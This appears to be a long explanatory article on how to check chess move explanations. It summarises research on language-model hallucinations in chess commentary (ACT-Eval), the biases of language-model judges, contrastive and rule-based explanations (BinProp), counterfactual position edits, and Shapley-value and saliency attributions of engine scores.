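*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACT-Eval, a system that splits chess comments into claims and checks most of them automatically. A person can also apply its splitting rules by hand. Each claim should state one fact and include every move that leads to the position it is about. Suppose an annotator writes that Nxd7 removes a defender, and that after Black replies Nh5, White can take the bishop on g6. On its own, "White can take the bishop on g6" may be false, because the capture may not be possible yet, so the second claim should read "after Nxd7 Nh5, White can take the bishop on g6". General advice, such as a reminder to control the centre, can be dropped.

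In one of Hebbar and colleagues' examples, the annotator praises a queen move from b1 to e4 for centralizing the queen, attacking the bishop on b4 and preparing an invasion along the e-file. The first claim is true because e4 is a central square, but it would be true of any queen move to e4. The second is false because the queen doesn't attack b4. It is on the same row as e4, so another piece must be blocking the queen on c4 or d4. The third is false because a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

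The verdict on the e-file is the most debatable, since a player can prepare to use a file that will open later. An annotator who meant this should have explained how the e5 pawn would disappear.

A checker also has to decide how literally to read a claim. ACT-Eval's instructions are strict about pieces, squares and legal moves but lenient about ordinary chess talk. "Wins a piece" refers to the material balance after the exchanges are over. "Forced" means that every other legal move is at least as bad. Before rejecting a claim, the language model judging it must restate what the annotator plainly meant and cite a result that refutes it.

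The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, still gets this wrong at times. One annotator wrote that after a black knight moved to c6, White could not stop it from reaching b4. GPT-5.4 tried several white replies, found that the knight could still reach b4, and marked the claim false, although this supported it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried the natural way to stop the knight, a pawn move to a3, found that it seriously worsened White's position, and accepted the claim.

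### Put judgements on a scale

To check whether a move is "a mistake", a checker needs to know how bad a mistake has to be. Losing 100 centipawns matters much more in a level position than in one that is already won. ACT-Eval therefore converts engine scores into winning chances with a formula from Lichess:

Win% = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·c)) − 1)

Here c is the score in centipawns from the point of view of the player choosing the move. A fall from 0 to −100 lowers the winning chance by 9.1 percentage points, while a fall from +900 to +800 lowers it by only 1.5. ACT-Eval compares the played move with the engine's best move. A move that loses up to 10 points counts as good, 10 to 20 as an inaccuracy, 20 to 30 as a mistake and more than 30 as a blunder. Lee and colleagues had graded moves in much the same way, using winning chances from the neural-network engine Leela.

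In the two-move tree, A's score of +0.6 converts to 55.5 per cent and B's −0.3 to 47.2 per cent. Taking the pawn lowers White's percentage by about 8 points, so it is still a good move on this scale. An annotator would be right to call it worse than declining but wrong to call it a mistake.

### How often language models get the chess wrong

Hebbar and colleagues used ACT-Eval to test six language models as annotators on 325 position-move pairs. They took 75 pairs from a textbook by Irving Chernev and 50 from annotated games of the 2026 Candidates Tournament. For the other 200, they chose positions where strong amateurs are likely to go wrong and paired each one once with the engine's best move and once with a predicted human mistake. Each model received the position and the move and wrote an explanation of the move for an intermediate player.

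GPT-5.4 then split every explanation into claims, and the claims into sub-claims. It checked them with more than fifteen tools, including ones that list legal moves, find the attackers of a square, play out a variation or get a score from Stockfish. Four of the models also wrote a second set of explanations with access to the same tools. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Wrong sub-claims, no tools | Wrong sub-claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
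|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8 | 7.5 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 45.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 9.2 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 | 14.4 | 30.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1 | not tested | 16.0 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | not tested | 13.9 | not tested |

The two Qwen models ran with their reasoning switched off. With it on, they often reached their output limit before writing any comment. In one case Qwen3-32B used its entire output trying to work out which pieces stood on a single row of the board.

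Tools cut GPT-5.4's rate of wrong sub-claims from 22.0 to 9.2 per cent. But ACT-Eval counts a claim as correct only if all its sub-claims are correct. By that measure, GPT-5.4's share of correct claims rose only from 53.9 to 59.4 per cent, so about two in five still contained an error.

The models also made different kinds of errors. The Qwen models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoided this, but without tools they lost track of the board in variations several moves long. With tools, the remaining errors were mainly tactical, such as claiming a threat that doesn't work or overlooking a defence. A human checker will therefore probably spend most of their time on claims about what happens after the move.

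*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, an older model. Five experienced amateurs rated comments on 50 moves. When GPT-4o received an engine's evaluation, its rate of references to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 0.46 to 0.28, but its rate of errors about long-term advantages barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.26.

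Models were even worse at judging moves without an engine. Hebbar and colleagues tested this on the 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, of which 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves with a precision of 12.8 per cent, so only five of those were bad. Picking 39 moves at random would have found about six. With tools, it criticized 43 moves, including all 41 bad ones. Most of that improvement must come from reading the engine's evaluation, not from understanding the move.

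### What the explanations leave out

An annotator can avoid errors by writing very little. In the ratings that Kim and colleagues collected, an older program that averaged nine words a comment scored 0.63 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o averaged 27 words and scored 0.36. But the older program's short comments scored only 0.15 for completeness. A checker who counts only errors will therefore favour annotators who write comments like "Black moves his queen to a safe square".

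To measure what was missing, Hebbar and colleagues split expert notes on 125 of the pairs into individual points and counted how many each explanation included. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools scored highest, covering 60.9 per cent of the points. Tools greatly improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but made no real difference to GPT-5.4, which apparently did not use the extra facts to find the important ideas. These figures are probably somewhat low, because on a sample of 25 explanations the automatic judge found 33 per cent of the experts' points, while two human checkers found between 41 and 47 per cent.

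Hebbar and colleagues rejected any expert notes that contradicted the engine, so the remaining notes were not a raw sample of human annotation either. Neither the main paper nor its appendices give the number rejected, which would have been a useful measure of how often good annotators are wrong about the chess. Kim and colleagues report an average correctness rating of 0.62 for comments written by people. This is only a rough substitute, because those people were forum users, not experts, and an average rating is not the share of comments that are true.

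### Language-model judges miss false claims

Asking a language model to grade a whole explanation is faster than checking each claim, but the model can give a high score to an explanation that is mostly wrong. Kim and colleagues' GCC-Eval has a language model score a comment from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, with an engine's evaluation as a hint for the first two. It has no separate score for truth. Hebbar and colleagues found that it gave 4.9 out of 5 to a comment in which two of three claims were wrong and none of the experts' ideas appeared.

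They then ran ACT-Eval and GCC-Eval on 500 comments. ACT-Eval marked at least half the sub-claims as wrong in 264 of them. GCC-Eval still gave 39.8 per cent of those 264 at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, and 25.0 per cent at least 4 for completeness.

Part of the problem is that the judge scores relevance, and a false claim about the right piece can still be relevant. But Kim and colleagues' human raters also scored relevance, and they gave GPT-4o's comments an average of 0.49, while GCC-Eval gave them 0.79. For comments written by people, the averages were nearly the same, 0.52 and 0.51. GCC-Eval may have scored GPT-4o's comments higher for their polished style, but the averages alone can't establish that.

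Tools help a judge find more errors but don't make it reliable. Hebbar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 29 claims that four human players had all confidently marked as wrong. It missed 48 per cent of them without tools and 21 per cent with tools.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) still uses language models to grade explanations for coherence and fluency. It measures accuracy by playing strength and uses puzzles to test whether the chess model can support its recommendations. Playing strength and puzzles are reasonable tests of the recommended moves, but a false sentence attached to a good move could pass all of these checks.

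The right chess vocabulary isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) used small samples of endgame puzzles to check whether GPT-4.1-mini's explanations mentioned the themes a player would expect. In pawn endings, the move was correct 14.0 per cent of the time when the explanation mentioned those themes and 11.1 per cent when it didn't. In rook endings, the figures were 9.2 and 14.3 per cent.

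### How far to trust ACT-Eval

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the three models compared, so Hebbar and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 225 of the pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge. The three models ranked in the same order. They take this as evidence that the comparison is robust, which is fair for the ranking but less so for the error rates, because each judge found fewer errors in its own explanations than the other judge did. GPT-5.4 found 9.5 per cent of its own sub-claims wrong and 7.5 per cent of Gemini's, while Gemini found 12.8 per cent of GPT-5.4's wrong and 3.2 per cent of its own. They nearly agreed on DeepSeek's explanations, at 14.3 and 15.3 per cent.

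Each judge was thus easier on its own model by three or four points. A model that misreads a position when it writes a comment may misread it the same way when it judges the comment. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hebbar and colleagues also found valid claims by Gemini that GPT-5.4 had rejected after misreading a tool's output.

The true error rates are probably higher than those in the table. Four players checked a sample of 50 GPT-5.4 verdicts. They agreed with it on 83 to 94 per cent of the claims it had rejected, but on only 14 to 57 per cent of those it had accepted. The second range comes from about fifteen claims and counts "mostly correct" as incorrect, so it somewhat overstates the disagreement.

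ACT-Eval also excludes claims that its tools cannot check, such as those about pressure, coordination, the initiative and a piece's most active square, which are common in strategic explanations. Gemini's 7.5 per cent error rate therefore covers only claims about things like piece positions and variations, and its strategic claims could be much more or much less accurate. Someone checking by hand can sometimes restate a strategic claim in terms of its consequences. For example, "White has pressure on the a-file" might become "Black must keep a rook on a8 or lose the pawn". If the annotator can't supply such a version, the claim should stay marked as unchecked.

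### True claims that miss the reason

An explanation can omit the main reason for a move even when every claim in it holds up on the board. In one of Hebbar and colleagues' positions, Black checks the white king by moving the queen to h4. A black rook on g5 stands between the two queens. If the king moves to g1, the only move that avoids immediate mate, the rook captures a bishop on g2 with check and uncovers an attack on White's queen. White has to respond to the check, and Black then takes the queen. One explanation described Black's active pieces, the exposed king and several threats. Hebbar and colleagues considered all of these claims defensible, but the explanation never mentioned the rook capture and scored zero for coverage.

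An explanation that covers every expert idea may still be wrong about the engine. ACT-Eval cannot detect this, because its splitting instructions drop claims about what a player feared or intended. "The engine declined the pawn because of the knight" would never reach the judge as a claim about the engine. Checking the board also can't show whether the knight or a trapped rook caused B's low score, which requires comparing the chosen move with the rejected one.

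If a claim about the board is false, it can't have been the engine's reason. A working engine calculates from the exact position, so if a queen on e4 doesn't attack b4, the engine can't have moved it there for that purpose. But if a claim about what follows the move is false, the engine may have made the same mistake. After Deep Blue's 44.Kf1, for example, "White is winning" was false, but it may well have been the search's result, since the drawing line was too deep for the search to reach. A checker should therefore test such claims twice, once as deeply as possible to see whether they are true and once at the depth in the log to see whether the engine could have relied on them.

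## Test whether the stated reason separates the chosen move from the alternative

A stated reason can be true of the move the engine chose and equally true of the move it rejected. Suppose an annotator writes that move A in the two-move tree is best because it keeps White's king safe. If the king is just as safe after B, its safety is no reason to prefer A.

### Why A rather than B

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. He found that people who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened instead of something else, usually the thing they expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and an explanation that addresses both is a contrastive explanation. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door because she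 is hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is a reason to do either.

Chess comments usually leave out the foil. "The bishop belongs on the long diagonal" might explain why White chose that square for the bishop, but not why White moved the bishop instead of castling. Lipton's Difference Condition, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) restates, requires the explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. In the two-move tree, that means citing something that follows A but not B.

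Naming a foil also reduces what the explanation has to cover. A full answer to "why A?" would include every leaf that mattered to the search, while an answer to "why A rather than B?" needs only a difference between the two. Lipton adds that the fact and the foil should have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Two moves from the same position meet this condition about as well as any pair could.

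The annotator still has to choose the foil. The engine's second choice is an obvious candidate, but if both moves carry out the same plan, a sound reason for the plan won't separate them. Another candidate is a strong player's move. In a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, for example, Anand pushed a pawn to d4 where Stockfish prefers c4, and a reader will want to know what is wrong with Anand's move.

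### Write the reason as a yes-or-no rule

To test a reason on many positions, a checker has to rewrite it as a rule that is either true or false of each position. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, write these rules as short Python functions and call them motifs, after the chess word for a recurring pattern.

The sentence about the knight might become "Black has no knight on d4, d5, e4 or e5 that is safe from White's pawns". This should be true after A, when White has declined the pawn, and false after B. To write this version, the checker has to define terms that the original sentence left open. The centre could be those four squares or the sixteen from c3 to f6, and the language models that Press and Golubev tested used both definitions. "Safe from White's pawns" could mean safe now or safe after any pawn advance. Each choice can change the result,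 so the checker should make both before looking at the test positions.

The vaguer a reason is, the more of its meaning is lost when it is translated into a rule. One of the models, Claude Opus 5, translated "the initiative" into a rule that the player to move has more safe checks available than the opponent would have. Many players would say that a side can have the initiative without a single check. If such a rule fails, the translation may be at fault rather than the reason.

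### Build the test positions

Testing a rule immediately after the move is usually too early, because the reason the move is good may appear on the board only several moves later. Press and Golubev therefore test rules on later positions in the line. They took 100 starting positions from master games in which exactly one move keeps a modest advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns (a winning chance of about 57 to 61 per cent on the Lichess scale). The alternative move scores at least 75 centipawns less and no more than +50. They left out forced mates and overwhelming advantages, where the explanation is often trivial.

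From each starting position, Stockfish 18 plays on after both moves, for at least six plies and until the position is quiet, meaning that neither king is in check and neither side has an obvious way to win material. The search then branches into several plausible continuations and collects more quiet positions, always with the same player to move as at the start. This produces three groups of positions.

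| Group | How play reaches the position | Shown to the model | Kept for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | The best move, then continuations that keep the advantage | 4 | 8 |
| Negatives | The weaker alternative, then continuations that keep roughly its lower score | 4 | 8 |
| Nearby negatives | The best move and a good continuation, then a later weak move that loses the advantage | 0 | 8 |

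The nearby negatives are meant to catch rules based on an irrelevant difference. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. Black has a pawn on d6 in the positives but not in the negatives, so "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two groups. But that pawn is weak evidence of which side is better, and it is still on d6 after the good line has gone wrong.

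A nearby negative is the position reached by following a good line to a late turn of the player with the advantage, then playing a weaker move and Stockfish's best reply. Its line differs from the good one only in the last two plies, and neither ending contains a capture or a promotion, so the two boards look much alike even though the player has lost the advantage in the negative. Every positive must also score at least 75 centipawns more than every negative of either kind.

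*Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss Approach* (Rabold et al., 2021) traces the idea behind this test to Patrick Winston, who in 1970 proposed teaching programs with "near misses", examples that almost fit a concept but don't. A program learns more about arches from two touching pillars under a roof, which are nearly an arch, than from a tower of blocks. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) applied a similar idea to language models by making small edits to test questions so that the right answer changed. Models scored up to 25 per cent lower on some of the edited sets than on the originals.

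### Score the rule

A rule should return True on positives and False on both kinds of negative. Its score is the lowest of its three accuracies on the 24 positions the model hasn't seen:

score = min(correct positives / 8, correct negatives / 8, correct nearby negatives / 8)

Suppose "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of all 8 positives, none of the 8 negatives and all 8 nearby negatives. Its accuracies are 100, 100 and 0 per cent. Its score is the minimum, zero, whereas the average would be 67 per cent. A rule that is true of every position also scores zero, because it gets every negative wrong. A rule that gets 7, 7 and 8 positions right in the three groups scores 87.5 per cent.

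Press and Golubev first tried direct prompting. They showed eight language models the four positives and four negatives for each starting position and asked for three general chess ideas, written as code, that separate the positives from the negatives. Average scores ranged from 3.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 17.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Most of the rules relied on shallow details of the board. One of Fable 5's was true whenever White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5, and one of GPT-5.5's was true whenever White had bishops on c1 and g2. Both fitted the eight boards the models had seen, as many accidental details would with so few boards, but they scored zero because they also held in every nearby negative. The same models occasionally found better rules. One from GPT-5.5, that an advanced white bishop attacks a square next to Black's king, scored 87.5 per cent.

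### BinProp looks for rules that work in many positions

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), has a model build a set of rules before it is given the move to explain. They collected 200,000 positions from games between strong Lichess players. The player to move is ahead by 125 to 250 centipawns in half of the positions and behind by the same amount in the other half. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposes a rule, a program runs it on all the positions, and the model receives the result.

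The program measures how much more often a rule f is true of winning positions than of losing ones:

Δ(f) = share of winning positions where f is true − share of losing positions where f is true

"The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps only rules with a Δ above one point. It also removes near-duplicates. If more than 70 per cent of the winning positions where a new rule holds also satisfy an existing rule, BinProp keeps only the rule with the larger Δ.

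To explain a move, BinProp checks each stored rule on the four positives and four negatives. A rule's fit is the share of positives where it is true or the share of negatives where it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp then ranks the rules by Δ times fit and picks the top three. This favours rules that matter in chess generally over rules that match the case at hand. Among Qwen3.5's rules, for example, a material lead has a Δ of 56.1, so it scores about 28 points with a fit of 50 per cent. Control of the centre has a Δ of 11.6, so it scores 11.6 points even with a perfect fit.

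The table gives average scores in per cent, with Press and Golubev's results for Go alongside those for chess.

| Model | Chess, direct | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 15.9 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 18.1 | 30.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 14.1 | 29.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
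| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 | 21.4 | 5.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.2 | 17.4 | 10.9 | 26.4 |

BinProp raised the chess average from 7.9 to 23.5 per cent. The gain is clear for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 4.2 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.4 to 8.8, so it may not have improved at all.

It is less clear which part of the method accounts for its performance. In short single runs, Fable 5 scored 10.5 per cent with the full feedback loop and 16.0 per cent when it proposed every rule independently, without seeing any results. Other models did better with feedback. The check against the eight example boards matters much more. When BinProp picked rules by Δ alone, Qwen3.5 scored 17.8 per cent with that check and 1.6 per cent without it.

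Press and Golubev also scored two earlier methods, using Fable 5 to write the explanations and translate them into rules. Kim and colleagues' commentary method scored 5.1 per cent, and Cui and colleagues' written plans scored 2.4 per cent. The comparison puts the plans at a disadvantage, because they tell a player how to answer each reply and can do that well without naming any feature that marks good positions.

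### Compare the averages with chance

Press and Golubev don't report a score for random guessing. If a program tossed a coin for each of the 24 positions, the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 35 per cent, which is higher than every score in the table.

This doesn't make the rules worse than useless, because coin tosses are independent, whereas a real rule tends to give the same answer on similar boards, and the nearby negatives are designed to look like positives. A rule that gives the same answer at every position in the good line will always score zero, however sensible it is. But an average of 29.6 per cent can't mean that the rules explain about 30 per cent of the engine's preferences, and it isn't evidence on its own that a typical rule has identified the move's purpose.

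A high score for a single rule is much better evidence. Coin tosses would reach 87.5 per cent only about once in 23,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme, because the positions within each group come from related lines and so aren't independent, and because someone who tries many rules will sometimes find a high score by chance. Press and Golubev report that picking the best rule for each position from all eight models, using the known answers, gives 66.0 per cent. Better selection may improve the results, as they suggest, but the best of 24 coin-toss rules would average about 60 per cent.

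### What changes in Go

For their Go test, Press and Golubev used 100 positions from expert games, along with the engine KataGo, which estimates how many points a player leads by. The best move had to keep a lead of 7.5 to 12.5 points. The test otherwise follows the chess one closely, with the same three groups and the same score.

In Go, direct prompting worked better than in chess for seven of the eight models, but it produced the same kind of brittle rule. One rule from Qwen3.5 required three black stones on a particular stretch of the board. BinProp's rules were closer to how Go players talk. One from Kimi-K3 estimated territory from the density of nearby stones. Another, from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared how many stones each side had in groups with only one or two liberties (the empty points next to a group that keep it from capture).

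BinProp improved every model's score in Go and shogi, but in draughts it lowered Fable 5's from 35.5 to 24.1 per cent. The highest scores were also in draughts, where six of the eight models scored above 40 per cent with BinProp. Averages from different games are therefore hard to compare.

Press and Golubev also applied their rules to AlphaGo's famous move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. They played out eight plies after this move and after KataGo's three top-ranked alternatives, and found three rules that hold after move 37 but not after the others. These rules are reasonable candidates for why the move is good, but they are less direct evidence of why AlphaGo chose it, because both the alternatives and the evaluations come from KataGo.

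### Do strong players prefer the higher-scoring explanations?

Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from direct prompting and from BinProp. Each question showed two positions and two explanations by the same model, and the player chose the explanation that more clearly showed why one position was better for White or Black. The players saw neither the method nor the score.

In 232 choices, they preferred BinProp 59.9 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.5 to 70.9. The interval includes 50 per cent, so the study doesn't establish a preference. They chose the explanation with the higher score 60.8 per cent of the time, with an interval from 49.8 to 71.5, which also just includes 50 per cent.

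When two masters judged the same question, they agreed 63 per cent of the time. If every master had preferred BinProp at the overall rate, whatever the question, two of them would have agreed about 52 per cent of the time. So the masters shared some opinions about particular explanations, but not many.

Press and Golubev note that the preference for BinProp rises to 74.6 per cent on questions where the masters were unanimous. Counting only unanimous verdicts would raise the figure anyway. If three masters answered each question independently and each had a 59.9 per cent chance of choosing BinProp, about 77 per cent of their unanimous verdicts would favour it. The interval for the unanimous questions is also so wide, from 48.4 to 94.7 per cent, that it rules out little.

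The test scores the Python rule, but the masters read an English version that a program and a language model wrote afterwards. The masters could therefore have preferred an explanation because it was better worded, regardless of which rule was better.

Even a clear preference would have been a judgement about the chess, not about how the engine chose its move. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They say that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

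### What a score says about the engine

Press and Golubev write that their score measures how well ideas separate favourable positions from unfavourable ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". For example, a rule about the bishop pair can score well on positions that Stockfish 18 evaluated, even though Stockfish has had no handcrafted terms since version 16.1.

The test uses only the engine's scores and the moves it plays. If two engines gave identical scores to the same positions, one by adding up handcrafted terms and the other with a network, every rule would get the same result with both. Treating that result as evidence of how either engine reasons assumes that programs which make the same decisions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the research on faithfulness makes this assumption, usually without stating it. It is false for chess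 engines, since plain minimax and alpha-beta search return the same move after examining very different numbers of positions.

A rule can get a perfect score without explaining anything. "Stockfish scores this position at +75 or more" would get all 24 positions right, because Press and Golubev sorted them by that score. BinProp forbids rules that call an engine, but a rule can become more like an engine's evaluation as it adds conditions. Of Fable 5's 20 rules, 19 combine several ideas. One of them holds if the player can win material, is attacking a weak pawn, has a safe advanced passed pawn, or has any of several other advantages, provided that the player isn't behind in material and has no pieces in danger. An annotator who cites such a rule should say which part of it was true in the position.

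A high score supports the claim about chess that the named feature goes with the advantage in positions like these. That makes the feature a good candidate for the engine's reason, but the engine may be responding to something else that usually accompanies it. The support is also provisional. Gardner and colleagues say their own edited questions can show that a rule is wrong but not that it is right, since nobody can test every nearby case. A rule that fails in one out of ten nearby positions would still pass all eight about 43 per cent of the time.

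A low score needs more careful interpretation than Press and Golubev's word "brittle" suggests. If the rule fails on the ordinary negatives, the feature is present after both moves, and the annotator should withdraw it or translate it better. But a rule that fails only on the nearby negatives may still describe the whole difference between A and B. For example, the rule that Black has no secure knight in the centre might be true in all the lines after A and false in all the lines after B. If White then spoils the good line by exposing the king, the knight still isn't in the centre, so the rule is true in every nearby negative and scores zero, just as the pawn on d6 does.

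The nearby negatives test whether a feature is enough to keep the advantage, which is a stricter requirement than Lipton's. An annotator who claims only that White avoided B because of the knight hasn't claimed that keeping the knight out guarantees a good position. This is a reason to report the three accuracies separately. A result of 100, 100 and 0 per cent could come from either the irrelevant pawn or the decisive knight, so a checker has to alter the position to tell them apart.

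## Change the position or the search and see whether the choice changes

A rule about a decisive knight and a rule about an irrelevant pawn can get the same score on a test that only compares positions reached in the engine's play. To tell them apart, a checker can run a counterfactual test by changing what the explanation cites and seeing whether the engine's choice changes. If White declined the pawn because of the black knight, the engine should take the pawn once the knight can't reach the centre.

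The checker should write down this prediction before running the engine, along with the result that would count against the explanation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers often skip this step. They collected 46 claims about programs that play video games, all based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a program's output. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were almost impossible to disprove, such as the claim that a program had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

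### Edits to the two-move tree

Suppose an annotator writes that the engine chose move A because it gains space, and that the extra space adds 0.2 to the score of every leaf under A. The checker can subtract that 0.2 and, in a separate run, weaken Black's refutation of move B.

| Change | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.6 | −0.3 | A |
| Lower every score under A by 0.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 | A |
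| Raise Black's second reply to B from −0.3 to +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.8 | B |

The engine still chooses A without the extra space, but it switches to B without the refutation of B. The choice therefore depended on the refutation. The extra space did raise A's score, and an annotator can fairly say so, but it doesn't explain why the engine chose A over B.

A leads by 0.9, so removing something worth less than that can't change the choice, while lowering A or raising B by more than 0.9 will change it whatever the engine's reason was. If the space had been worth 1.0, removing it would have left A at −0.4 and the engine would have chosen B. An edit should therefore remove everything the annotator named and nothing else. For the refutation, that could mean deleting Black's second reply, which leaves B at +1.1.

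In one version of the example, the knight's outpost was the largest item against B, at 0.60. Removing it raises B only to +0.3, and the engine still plays A, so the knight explains the choice less well than the size of that item might suggest. In the other version, a trapped rook counted 1.30 against White. Freeing the rook raises B to +1.0, and the engine takes the pawn instead.

The result also depends on how the program searches. If it averaged all replies equally, the space edit would lower A to +0.57, and it would choose B at +0.73. But with the uneven visits from the earlier Monte Carlo example, A would still lead by about half a pawn after the same edit. The checker should therefore use the same program and amount of search as the original run.

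### Remove or move a piece

If the evaluation function is handcrafted, a programmer can set one weight to zero and rerun the search, which comes close to editing the search tree. A neural network has no separate weight for a knight's outpost, so the person testing the explanation usually has to change the position.

It is usually better to move the black knight to a square from which it can't reach the centre in time, or to add a white pawn that can drive it away, than to remove it. Removing the knight is simpler, but it also puts White a knight ahead, and the engine may then choose a different move because trades favour the side with more material. The checker should also make a control edit of similar size that leaves the knight's route open, such as moving another black piece. If the explanation is true, the engine should take the pawn after the first edit and decline it after the control.

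A changed move is weak evidence for an explanation unless the test includes a control. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes Go positions in which adding one or two stones that don't affect the result makes a strong program play a move that even beginners can see is bad. The researchers searched for such positions, so they may be rare, but a checker who added one of those stones could wrongly conclude that it had removed the reason for the original move. The problem is more common with language models. When Parfenova shifted a king or pawn in 25 chess puzzles, the model's move changed in 96 per cent of the variants.

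Scores also shift after edits that shouldn't matter. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) measured this with Leela, which uses the same scale from −1 to +1 as AlphaZero. Swapping the two sides' positions changed the score by more than 0.05 in 0.4 per cent of 400,000 positions. Playing the only legal move, which can't affect the result under best play, changed it by that much in 6.3 per cent. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of these shifts only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A small change in score after an edit may therefore have nothing to do with the stated reason.

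Repeated runs help here too. If the engine played A in thirteen of twenty runs before the edit and eleven of twenty after it, the edit may have had no effect.

### Divide the score among the pieces

Removing one piece measures its effect while all the others stay on the board. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages that effect over every combination of the other pieces. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, uses it to divide an engine's score among the pieces. For a position with n pieces besides the kings, the value of piece i is

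φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in the set, and f is White's winning chance with only those pieces and the two kings on the board. Adding the pieces in every possible order and averaging the change in f when piece i is added gives the same value.

In Spinnato's first example, White has rooks on e3 and e4 and Black has a queen on c6. Stockfish's scores, converted to winning chances, are as follows.

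| Pieces besides the kings | White's winning chance (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| Queen | 1.7 |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3 |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0 |
| Queen and rook on e4 | 27.7 |
| Queen and rook on e3 | 28.3 |
| Both rooks | 99.7 |
| All three | 50.0 |

With three pieces, the weight is 1/3 when the queen joins no other piece or both rooks, and 1/6 when it joins one rook:

φ(queen) = ⅓(1.7 − 50) + ⅙(27.7 − 98.3) + ⅙(28.3 − 98.0) + ⅓(50 − 99.7) ≈ −56

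Each rook gets about +28. The three values add up to zero, which is the difference between the full position and the one with only kings.

Spinnato warns that these attributions are averages over many boards, so they don't give the effect of removing a piece from this one. Removing the queen from the full position raises White's chance by 49.7 points, not 56, and removing the rook on e4 lowers it by 21.7, not 28.

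The number of boards doubles with each extra piece. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about fourteen pieces, which give 16,384 boards and took around five minutes on a laptop. The method also can't assign a value to a king, because an engine can't score a board without one. In one of his examples, the best move is a quiet king move, 44.Kg1, so the explanation leaves out the piece that moves.

Even an exact attribution of this kind explains the score of the position, not the choice of move. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show the difference in noughts and crosses. Their program always draws against a perfect opponent, so its expected result is the same in every position. In one position, it must block a line or lose. When they divide the predicted result among the nine squares, every square gets zero,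 even though two of the opponent's marks force the move. Those two marks get the most credit when they measure how hiding a square would change the program's play and therefore its result.

An annotator can detect this problem by asking whether the attribution would change if the engine had chosen another move. Spinnato's attribution would stay the same because it uses only the score of the position. To explain a choice, the annotator has to divide up something that differs between the moves, such as the 0.9 gap between A and B.

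### Saliency maps for a chosen move

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) had already tried to solve this problem in *Explain Your Move* with a saliency map for chess. They remove one piece at a time and measure how much this lowers the chosen move's score relative to the scores of the other moves. In one position, Stockfish plays a bishop to b6, where it traps a rook and a queen. The knight that protects the bishop should get a lot of credit because removing it hurts this move in particular, whereas removing White's own queen changes the scores of all the moves by a similar amount, so the queen should get little.

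They first convert the moves' scores Q into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = e^Q(a) / (sum of e^Q over all moves)

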